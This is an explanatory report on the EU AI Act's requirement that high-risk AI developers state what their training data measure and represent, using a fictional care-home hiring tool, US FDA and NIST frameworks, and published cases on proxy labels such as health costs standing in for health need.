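# Stating the use case and what the training data measure in high-risk AI development

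## What the law asks developers to state, and the terms needed to read it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts AI systems by risk and sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Several of the requirements concern data. Article 10(2)(d) requires the developer of a high-risk system to formulate the assumptions behind its data, in particular about what the data measure and represent.

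A hiring model illustrates such an assumption. An employer trains a model on its personnel files, and the model accurately predicts how long new employees will stay. The employer then takes a short predicted stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects the applicant. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) use a similar case to distinguish three steps: applying a pattern found among other people to one person, attributing a personal quality to that person, and choosing an action. Good predictions of length of stay lend some support to the first step, but they do not establish the second or justify the third. Length of stay also reflects working conditions and outside opportunities, since people leave when the pay is poor or they get a better offer. A more accurate model would forecast departures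 better, but it would not give the employer stronger evidence that an applicant lacks diligence.

### The basic terms

Training data are the records from which a model learns. The European Commission's *Article 3* expresses the same idea in narrower terms, as data that developers use to fit a system's learnable parameters. In the hiring case, each record describes one past employee, with columns for details such as education and earlier jobs. The column for the number of months the person stayed is the label, the recorded value that the model learns to predict. Developers also use validation data to tune the training process, and testing data to check the finished system independently before they sell it or put it to use. Article 10 covers all three.

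No column in the data records diligence, which is a construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, defines this term from psychological testing as the attribute a test is meant to measure. Health need and job competence are also constructs. When a developer uses a recorded quantity in place of a construct, the quantity is a proxy, and the claim that it can stand for the construct is a measurement assumption. A complete measurement assumption specifies the people and the setting as well as the quantity and the construct, because the same column can be a reasonable proxy at one workplace and a poor one at another. The employer's complete assumption would be that months in the job stand for diligence among office staff at this firm.

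Whether a label is a proxy depends on what the user wants to learn from it. An employer who only wants to know how many vacancies to expect next year can use length of stay without the difficult step of inferring a personal quality from it. Someone still has to decide whether a transfer to another branch counts as leaving.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a measurement as a measure of the construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* takes two main threats to it from a 1995 article by Messick. The first is construct under-representation, where the measurement leaves out part of the construct. For example, length of stay does not measure how carefully a person works. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores vary with something outside the construct, such as the length of the commute. Reliability, a separate property, is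 the degree to which repeated measurements of the same case agree. The label in the hiring case is about as reliable as a label can be, because a payroll office will report the same leaving date every time, but it is still weak evidence of diligence.

It might seem that enough data would settle what a column stands for. Mukundan and colleagues give a short argument that it cannot. Let o stand for everything on record about a person, label included, and z for the hidden quality. The records fix p(o), how often each combination of recorded values occurs. An account of how the hidden quality goes with the records is a conditional distribution, q(z | o). Multiply the two and the result is a complete description of recorded and hidden facts together:

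p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing this over all values of z gives p(o), whichever q one started with. So the files fit equally well whether the long-stayers are the diligent employees or the ones who had no other offers. More files of the same kind make the estimate of p(o) more precise but don't help a developer choose q. Similarly, a hundred recorded cases in an epidemic may mean that 200 people caught the disease and testing found half of them, or that 1,000 did and testing found a tenth. To choose between such accounts, a developer needs something from outside the records, such as a second measurement, a suitable study design or knowledge of how the workplace runs. A developer who reads the model's output as diligence has already chosen one, whether or not anybody wrote it down. This is the best reason for a legal duty to formulate assumptions.

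Some labels are well founded. Mukundan and colleagues point to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that leaves visible marks on the retina. A 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues compared a model's readings of retinal photographs with a reference standard derived from ophthalmologists' judgments, and the model did well. A clinical definition ties the label to the disease, and the photographs show the retina, where the disease appears. Both facts support the claim that the system detects the disease in photographs. The further claim that a given clinic should let the system guide referrals or treatment needs evidence from that clinic's patients and cameras.

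### The clause and the provisions around it

The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires that training, validation and testing data undergo data governance practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system. Of the eight lettered points on what those practices concern, point (d) is the formulation of assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

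The Act does not define "measure" or "represent". It is more useful to read them as separate demands, though a lawyer could treat them as near-synonyms. "Measure" concerns the columns of the data, such as whether length of stay stands for diligence. "Represent" concerns the rows, meaning which people and circumstances the records stand for. Data can meet one demand and fail the other. An employer with complete files on everyone who ever applied would still lack a measure of diligence if the only outcome on file were length of stay. If an employer had an excellent test of diligence but gave it only to the graduates it hired in one city, the results would represent few of next year's applicants.

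Mukundan and colleagues make much the same distinction and add a third problem. A record may be inaccurate, it may accurately record something other than the construct, or it may cover only a selected part of the population. For example, employers see job performance mainly for the people they hired. This is an instance of selective labels, meaning outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Correcting errors in the files helps only with inaccuracy. Inaccuracy falls under Article 10(3), which requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". A developer who cleans a data set thoroughly can therefore satisfy that requirement even if the data measure something other than the construct.

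The requirements in Article 10 all depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", together with the context and conditions of that use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition. The provider sets the purpose through its instructions for use, advertising and sales statements as well as its technical documentation. If the engineers of a hiring model write "predicts length of stay" in the technical file while the sales team offers customers a way to find diligent staff, the purpose on a natural reading includes finding diligent staff, and the provider must state an assumption that links length of stay to diligence. Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended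 purpose", so a high score against the label is evidence of performance in the legal sense only to the extent that the label represents what the provider has promised.

A provider will find it hard to carry out the neighbouring points of paragraph 2 without stating the assumption in (d). Point (a) covers design choices, including the choice of label, which is one of the largest. Point (b) covers how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The original purpose affects what the data record. For example, a payroll office logs leaving dates to stop paying people and doesn't need to log why they left. Point (e) requires the provider to assess the availability, quantity and suitability of the data sets, and it can't judge suitability before saying what each column stands for.

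Point (f) requires an examination for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A hiring model creates that loop when the people it favours are hired and their personnel files are later used as its data. If women at the firm left sooner because shifts clashed with school hours, length of stay would partly measure the shift pattern, and an employer who treated it as a measure of diligence would rate women lower because of the firm's scheduling. Point (g) requires measures against any biases found. Point (h) requires the provider to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The missing outcomes of rejected applicants are an obvious example of such a gap.

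Paragraph 3 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 requires them to take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional features of the place of use, to the extent the purpose requires. Under paragraph 6, if a system's developers did not train a model, these requirements apply only to its testing data. An example is a scoring formula that experts wrote by hand. Such a formula can still rest on a false measurement assumption. If the test set scores applicants by length of stay, the formula will do well on the test by predicting length of stay.

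The clause refers to formulating assumptions, but does not itself require evidence that they are true or set a standard for how good that evidence should be. Points (e) to (h) and paragraph 3 supply some of what is missing. Guidelines may supply more, since Article 96 of the Act gives the Commission the task of explaining how to apply Articles 8 to 15.

### Where the wording came from

The clause dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which referred to "relevant assumptions, notably" those about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A table on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the proposal beside the amendments that the European Parliament voted for in 2023. Parliament deleted "relevant", and the final text also omits it and replaces "notably" with "in particular". The table gives no reason for the deletion, but it removes the excuse that a developer had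 thought an assumption irrelevant.

Parliament's changes elsewhere in the article had more effect. The Commission's paragraph 2 required "appropriate" practices but did not specify what they should be appropriate to, and its paragraph 3 required, without qualification, that data be representative, free of errors and complete. Parliament tied both requirements to the intended purpose, and the final Act does too. Parliament also proposed that paragraph 3 cover data sets "including the labels". The final article omits those words, but they remain in the preamble, as shown in *Recital 67*, a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty. The omission from the article probably matters little, since a label is a column in the data set like any other.

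Parliament also lost a more important amendment, which would have made paragraph 4 cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The final text mentions only the purpose. A provider that sells a forecast of length of stay, and consistently describes it as one, can therefore meet Article 10 without asking whether the column measures diligence, even if it can guess how customers will read the number. Article 9, on risk management, does cover foreseeable misuse.

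### Who must comply, and from when

Article 10 sets requirements for data sets but doesn't specify who must meet them. Article 16 places that duty on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. An employer that builds a hiring model for its own use is both provider and deployer. Parliament had proposed that a contract could make the deployer responsible where only the deployer holds the data, but Article 10 as it stands contains no such paragraph. A provider that trains on a customer's files therefore has to find out what those files measure. Fines for breaching most operators' duties run up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to an annotated edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU)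 2024/1689)*.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The same regulation left point (d) of Article 10 unchanged, but it reworded paragraphs 1 and 6 and moved paragraph 5, on the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, to a new Article 4a.

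Secondary sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of these changes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The Official Journal published the regulation, dated 8 July, on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May, which matches none of these steps and may be a mistake for 29 June.

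There are exceptions for some products. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to it that apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit particular duties, including those in Article 10, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Systems already on the market have a longer exemption. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the European Union's amendments, lawfully selling one unit before that date extends the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring model in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers for years without formulating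 any assumptions under Article 10. If the company intends the system for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030.

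## How to define the use case so that it settles what the data must show

The Act ties its data requirements to the system's intended purpose but provides no template for describing that purpose. To work out what the data must show, a developer needs a more detailed written statement, the use-case definition. Eight elements of it matter for the data: the decision the system informs, the action that follows, the people concerned, the moment of prediction, the time horizon, the setting, the person who acts on the output, and the practice the system replaces. Each element commits the developer to an assumption about the records.

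### A tool for hiring care assistants

A fictional company runs 40 care homes for older people and wants software to help it recruit care assistants. It has personnel files on everyone it employed over the past three years. Its data team proposes "left within 12 months" as the label, because payroll already holds the dates. The project brief reads, "The tool finds good candidates."

Nobody at the company would object to that brief, which is the trouble with it. A home manager may take "good" to mean patient with confused residents, while the finance director takes it to mean unlikely to cause another round of recruitment. Almost any favourable-sounding column would fit, so nobody can show that a particular column doesn't. A precise definition might read as follows:

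> The company wants care assistants who work competently and stay. The day after a vacancy for a permanent care assistant closes, the tool uses only the application forms to rank everyone who applied to that home by their chance of leaving the company within 12 months of their first shift. The home's manager interviews the ten applicants ranked least likely to leave and chooses among them. The tool will run in all 40 homes and replace the manager's reading of the forms.

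This version exposes at least eight assumptions that the brief leaves out of sight.

| Element | What the definition specifies | What the company now assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whom to interview for one vacancy | Leaving early marks out the less suitable applicants to the same home |
| Action | Applicants below tenth place get no interview | People leave for reasons they bring with them, not reasons the home could remove |
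| People concerned | Everyone who applies for a permanent post | The people it hired resemble the people who apply |
| Moment of prediction | The day after the vacancy closes | Every input column holds what the form contained that day |
| Time horizon | 12 months from the first shift | It has followed every past employee for the full 12 months |
| Setting | All 40 homes | The homes record leaving in the same way, and the same answers predict it |
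| Person who acts | The home's manager | The manager reads the rank as a forecast of leaving and nothing more |
| Practice replaced | The manager's reading of the forms | Patterns among people whom managers selected will hold when managers stop selecting |

A manager chooses among people who applied to one home, so a test result that pools several homes can overstate how much the model helps. Suppose two homes each hired 100 people, and within a year 60 had left the first and 20 had left the second. Suppose also that a model predicts who will leave using only the home where each person worked. If one leaver and one stayer are picked at random from the 200, the chance that the leaver comes from the first home and the stayer from the second is 60/80 × 80/120, or 0.50. The chance that both come from the same home, and so get equal scores, is about 0.42. Counting a tie as half a success, the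 model ranks the pair correctly about 71% of the time, but within either home it does no better than chance.

The stated aim also raises doubts about the proposed label, "left within 12 months". The label covers both an assistant whom the home dismissed for rough handling and one who left to train as a nurse, whom the manager would gladly hire again. Payroll may also apply it to an assistant who moved to a sister home, which the definition does not count as leaving.

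The action matters because the same forecast can support different responses. At one home, many early leavers might quit because the last bus goes before the late shift ends. A model may learn that applicants from certain postcodes leave early, and the manager will stop interviewing them, although they would have stayed if the shift ended twenty minutes sooner. If the company instead used the forecast to decide which new staff should get a mentor, it would need records showing whether mentoring keeps people from leaving, but it would no longer need to assume that people leave for fixed personal reasons.

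The model can use only information that the company had recorded by the moment of prediction. Interview scores and first-month absences are easy to identify as later information, but columns that someone has since overwritten are harder to spot. For example, if the personnel system shows only an employee's latest qualifications, an assistant who stayed for two years has had time to earn a care certificate at work, while one who left after six weeks has not. In an export made today, the certificate will predict staying very well because staying led to the certificate. An applicant who already has one earned it elsewhere, and it may predict little. The error will not show up in testing if the test set comes from the same export. To avoid it, the data team has to use the original application forms or a dated history of each field.

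With steady hiring, a third of the people in a three-year export will have started less than 12 months ago. If the data team labels everyone without a leaving date as a stayer, someone who started last month counts as a success. Removing only the recent hires who are still employed produces the opposite error, because the only recent hires remaining in the data are then those who left. The simplest remedy is to leave out everyone who started in the last 12 months, though this discards the company's newest records. Limiting the use case to permanent jobs also matters, because a nine-month contract to cover someone's leave ends within the 12 months regardless of the employee.

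The practice that the tool replaces shaped the records. Suppose managers have for years rejected applicants who cannot work nights. Nearly all past employees could, so the records contain almost nothing about what happens when an assistant can't, and the model will probably give no weight to an applicant's answer about nights. Once the tool reads the forms in the managers' place, applicants who cannot work nights can reach the top ten. The old practice is also the standard for judging the tool. If 35 of every 100 people hired under it left within a year, the company needs to know whether fewer would leave with the tool, and a comparison with random selection would not show that.

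The last two elements, the setting and the manager, also need careful definition. The setting matters because homes may label the same event differently. When an assistant resigns, one home may enter a leaving date, while another keeps the person on its books for occasional shifts. The manager's use of the ranking depends on what else they see. A manager who also reads the forms learns little from a ranking that mostly reflects previous care experience, because the form already lists it. A manager who sees only the ranking may take fourteenth place as a judgment on the applicant's character.

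A team should write the use case definition before it looks through the available columns. The care company's data team started with the columns and chose a label because payroll had the dates. A definition written afterwards would probably have described whatever use those dates suited.

### How the Commission reads intended purpose

A company that builds a tool for its own homes controls both the definition and the use, but a vendor has less control because customers learn about a product from its website and demonstrations as well as its manual. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, address this problem. They cover only whether a system counts as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements. But it notes in the draft that the intended purpose also matters for assessing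 compliance with those requirements, which include Article 10, so its reading of "intended purpose" will probably apply to data too.

The Commission wants providers to describe a system's functions "leaving no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use", and to describe the contexts if there are several. For systems with more than one purpose, it considers contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as the instructions, sales material and technical documentation mentioned in the Act's definition of intended purpose. If these documents present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

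A disclaimer does not help if the rest of the presentation contradicts it. For example, a vendor of "workforce analytics" might exclude recruitment in its terms of service but show the software sorting application forms in its demonstration video. Under the draft, the purpose would then include recruitment. If the vendor had trained its model to forecast resignations among current staff, it would have to justify the recruitment use, possibly without any applicant data.

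The Commission separates the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside it, but then uses foreseeability to decide how far the purpose of a broadly marketed system extends. These two steps are in some tension, but they fit together if the test is whether the provider has clearly and consistently excluded the use. If a provider described the purpose vaguely, uses it regarded as its customers' misuse would then be part of the intended purpose. This would restore a little of the coverage Parliament lost when the final Article 10 omitted foreseeable misuse.

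The care-home tool would be high-risk on this reading, even though it only puts application forms in order for a manager. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the draft treats analysing and filtering applications as a single high-risk continuum where this may restrict access to jobs. Another firm, Arthur Cox, points out that human involvement doesn't affect the classification, because it can't change the purpose or the area of use. Naming the manager in the definition therefore doesn't take the tool out of the high-risk class, though it does help the company work out what its data must show.

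Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national authorities should follow too. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December.

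### Context of use and the MAP function

Two US agencies have developed formats that a developer can borrow. One is in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first states the "question of interest", the decision or concern that the model addresses. It then defines the "context of use", the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. The description should cover what the company will model, how it will use the outputs, and whether it will also use other evidence to answer the question.

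The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed under inpatient monitoring for 24 hours after the dose. The sponsor wants to send low-risk participants home. A model will sort participants by risk, using baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its output alone will determine who goes home. In the second example, a model checks images of vials of Drug B for the wrong fill volume. The manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model is not the sole basis for releasing the product.

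These descriptions feed into a risk rating with two components. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision could be. Model risk is high for Drug A, which rates high on both, and medium for Drug B, which has high decision consequence but low model influence. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail for riskier uses. By the same reasoning, the care-home tool has high influence, because nobody reads the form of an applicant it ranks eleventh.

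The FDA then asks sponsors to explain how they established labels, why the development data suit the context of use, and whether the test data apply to it. If a person works with the model's output, the evaluation should measure how the person and the model perform together. The sponsor of Drug A has more complete outcome data than the care company. Every earlier participant stayed under observation, so the sponsor's records show who had the reaction, including among people the model would now send home. The care company doesn't know how the applicants it turned away would have fared.

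The part of the FDA's procedure most useful to other developers may be its options for when the evidence falls short. The sponsor can add other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, or change the modelling approach. It can also reject or revise the context of use. The care company could change the use to match its evidence by having managers read every form with the ranking beside it, or by limiting the tool to homes with reliable leaving dates.

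The current version is still the January 2025 draft. The FDA drug centre's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News listed it in July 2026 as awaiting finalisation. Bilodeau (2026) reported that month in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

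The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, covers similar ground in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations use MAP to establish the context of a system and to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead with it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the function into numbered outcomes, four of which bear directly on a use-case definition:

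- MAP 1.1 covers intended purposes, settings, types of users and their expectations, relevant laws and norms, and assumptions about the system's purposes, uses and risks.
- MAP 2.2 covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output.
- MAP 2.3 covers the selection of data, including their availability, representativeness and suitability, and "construct validation", meaning checks on construct validity.
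- MAP 3.3 covers the scope of application that the organisation is aiming for.

MAP is broader than the FDA's context of use because it also covers effects on communities and society. It also names construct validation, which the FDA's draft does not. The FDA's format is better for drafting because it requires a company to state exactly what the model does and what else will inform the decision. MAP has no comparable formula, so two teams could document MAP 1.1 at very different levels of detail. Neither agency lists the moment of prediction or the time horizon as a separate item. The Drug A example includes both, since the model uses baseline values and monitoring lasts 24 hours, but a developer who followed either format mechanically could leave them out.

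Version 1.0 of the framework, from 2023, remains current while NIST revises it. A White House plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page. This could affect MAP 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish the context. The four outcomes above have no obvious connection to those subjects.

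### Narrow and broad definitions

The care company's definition covers one job at one employer. A vendor would want a broader one, since a tool for "care-sector recruitment" has many more potential buyers. But the evidence must cover more with each extension. Three jobs in three countries make nine combinations, and an overall accuracy figure can hide failures in most of them. Suppose care assistants in one country supply 80% of the test cases. If the tool is right 80% of the time for them and 50% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 74%.

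A developer can claim only a narrow use and still collect data from many employers. Forty homes may produce only a few hundred early leavers, too few to learn much about smaller groups of applicants. Records from many employers would provide more cases and let the developer check whether the same answers predict leaving under different managers and rates of pay. This would help show whether a pattern reflects the applicants or the company that hired them.

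A provider can also define a use case narrowly to exclude people for whom the tool works badly. Suppose the care-home tool works badly for applicants without previous care experience, and the vendor responds by defining its use as ranking experienced applicants. If managers will predictably run every form through it anyway, the definition makes the vendor's documentation look better but doesn't help the inexperienced applicants at the bottom of the list. The Commission's draft would at least require the vendor to describe the limit clearly and consistently in all its materials. It would be more reliable to build the limit into the software, so that it sends inexperienced applicants' forms to the manager unranked.

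Some products have too many uses to define one by one. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI. An approach like this may suit a system that answers many sorts of clinical question. There is less reason to use one for a tool that ranks job applicants, because the developer can name the decision in advance and usually find out what records exist about it.

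The narrow definition is the better starting point for such a tool, and the company can widen it one element at a time as it gathers evidence. If it wants to add nurses, for example, it changes the people concerned and checks whether the same answers on the form predict leaving among nurses. It should then review the other elements, because changing one can make another unsuitable. A nurse who gives three months' notice in the tenth month leaves in the thirteenth, and would count as a stayer.

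## How to choose the quantity the model learns to predict

A use-case definition states which decision the model will inform, but the developer still has to choose the label. At the care company, several columns other than "left within 12 months" could have been the label. This choice matters more than most later ones because the model learns to predict the effects of everything that influences the label, including influences unrelated to the decision.

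### From construct to label

Social scientists have a long-standing method for linking constructs to records, which they call measurement modelling. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, proposed it as a way to anticipate harms from machine learning systems before anyone uses them. A measurement model states how a construct relates to the quantities on record, and an error model states how the recorded values miss the true ones. The simplest example is a person's height, h, which someone measures several times with a ruler:

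reading = h + error

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings gets close to the true height, h. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but that men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles doesn't remove that error, because most of the errors are in the same direction.

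A developer who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, makes both kinds of assumption. The measurement model might be that status follows income, which fails for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. The error model might be that the recorded income is correct. Recorded income could be wrong in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who was paid a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit.

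A training label can fail in the same ways. Let y be the label, z the construct on the same scale, u some other influence and e random error:

y = z + b × u + e

A well-trained model predicts the average label among people with the same inputs x. Random error averages out, which leaves

average of y given x = average of z given x + b × average of u given x

More data does not remove the last term, so a model trained to predict who leaves early gives lower scores to applicants from postcodes without a late bus.

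A developer can keep such influences in view by working in four steps: name the construct, list the recorded quantities that could stand for it, work out how each could differ from it, and then choose. The care company wants assistants who "work competently and stay", so it has two constructs. It can measure staying almost directly from its records once it has decided how to treat transfers. Competence has to be described first, and managers may disagree about the description. One may think mainly of giving medicines correctly, another of patience with confused residents. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state which understanding of a construct they are measuring, even if not everyone agrees on it.

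The team can then list candidate labels for competence, including records that other departments hold.

| Candidate label | Why it might reflect competence | How it could come apart from competence |
|---|---|---|
| Left within 12 months | Poor assistants may give up or lose the job | Low pay, late buses and nursing courses also make people leave |
| Dismissed for poor work | A manager judged the work unacceptable | Managers differ in strictness, and some weak assistants resign first |
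| Passed probation | A manager judged the work acceptable after a trial period | A home that is short of staff may pass nearly everyone |
| Supervisor's yearly rating | The supervisor has seen the work | Assistants who left early have no rating, and supervisors use the scale differently |
| Complaints from families | Relatives notice some poor care | Residents without visitors have nobody to complain for them |

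Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, two of which help fill in the last column. Weak content validity is much the same as Messick's construct under-representation, and weak discriminant validity means that the measurement also varies with some other construct, such as a home's staffing problems. The other five are whether the measurements look plausible, agree with established measures, predict related facts, support known hypotheses and have acceptable consequences in use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade the output of other models.

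All five candidates are flawed, so to choose between them the company has to ask who would be harmed by each one's errors. Relatives rarely visit at night, so night staff receive fewer complaints, and a model trained on complaints would favour applicants who resemble past night staff. If the homes in one city are strict about probation, a model trained on probation results would give applicants from that city lower scores. How accurately a model can predict each column is a separate question and a poor reason for choosing one, though companies often choose on that basis.

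### How teams settle on a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a company chose what its model should predict, drawing on the six months one of the researchers spent working in its data science team. A subsidiary, given the pseudonym CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Its project manager hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. The staff first defined a good lead as someone a dealer would finance, and planned to learn this from dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them. The company had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the staff used "credit score above 500" as the label.

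Passi and Barocas call this "a *chain* of proxies", and replacing one link with another changed what the software would do. A model of dealers' decisions would send each person to the dealer most likely to lend, so nearly everyone would have some chance of a loan. With a credit-score cut-off of 500, people who scored lower might not reach any dealer, even though some dealers had financed such customers before. But dealers' past decisions may reflect their prejudices, and a credit-score cut-off could introduce dealers to customers they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas don't rank the two versions, but they report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either.

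The project ended because the label was hard to predict. CarCorp had scores only as ranges, and many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the threshold. The models did little better than chance for these people. If the models had done better, the company would probably have gone ahead with a label three steps removed from what it wanted to know.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues found similar pressures in other fields. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), they interviewed eight data scientists from education and seven from healthcare in late 2023 about how they had chosen their labels. "Bricolage" means making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a label required, and portability, meaning how easily other schools or clinics could use the same definition.

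They were much more flexible about validity than about predictive performance. One of them would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The model that used only each person's care home would have passed with 0.71, even though it was useless for choosing between people in the same home. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that such cut-offs are popular because performance is a single number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

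The researchers recruited a small group from their own professional networks, so other data scientists might behave differently, but the individual accounts are still informative. One data scientist who was predicting complications of diabetes switched to a kidney outcome because heart problems were hard to predict. The model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the definition of that outcome, so some of the improvement may have been circular. The data scientist accepted this because the project's aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic. Another wanted to measure students' engagement with a model that combined several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features. A single outcome they regarded as "hard data" was easier to defend.

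Guerdan and colleagues argue that teams should be able to revise the label after they start working with the data, because people often discover what a column means only by working with it. One interviewee and a vet revised the definitions of animal diseases 20 to 30 times, each time looking at animals that the current rule had put in the wrong group. They couldn't have anticipated all those cases. Guerdan and colleagues recommend that teams set minimum standards for validity and the other criteria at the start, so that they can't lower one standard a little with each revision.

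Their objection is persuasive for labels but much weaker for constructs. The care company can revise its rule on transfers as often as the files require, as long as it keeps the same idea of competence. At CarCorp, the meaning of a good lead changed each time the available data changed. If a team kept a dated list of the labels it tried, with the reason for each switch, an outsider could see whether the construct had changed along with the label.

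### Health costs as a proxy for health need

US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Unusually for outsiders, they had the product's inputs, predictions and training label, as well as data on the patients' later health.

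The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software gave each patient a risk score every year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who received more information and considered whether to enrol them.

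At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their measurements of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also indicated worse health, so the finding did not depend only on counting diagnoses.

The software learned to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race. Judged by later spending, it treated Black and white patients almost equally. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked only whether the predictions matched later spending would have found little wrong.

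The problem arose because spending reflected illness differently for Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two causes. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, even with insurance, because of distance, transport, work or childcare. Race can also affect care directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients and those patients' distrust of the health system.

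The researchers write that accurate cost prediction "necessarily means being racially biased on health". A simplified calculation shows how accurate predictions could produce the wrong selection. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to any patient's costs, and Black patients cost $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients. A white patient with five conditions then costs $10,000, and a Black patient with five costs $8,200. If the software predicts both amounts perfectly and the programme admits everyone at $10,000 or above, it admits the white patient but not the Black patient, who would need the equivalent of 5.9 conditions to qualify. A better model of spending could not close this gap, because the predictions are already correct.

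Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, presumably because past costs and procedures already reflected the difference in care. Comparing average spending would not have revealed the shortfall, because Black patients in the sample had more illnesses and so cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 against $7,540. The researchers saw it only when they compared equally sick people.

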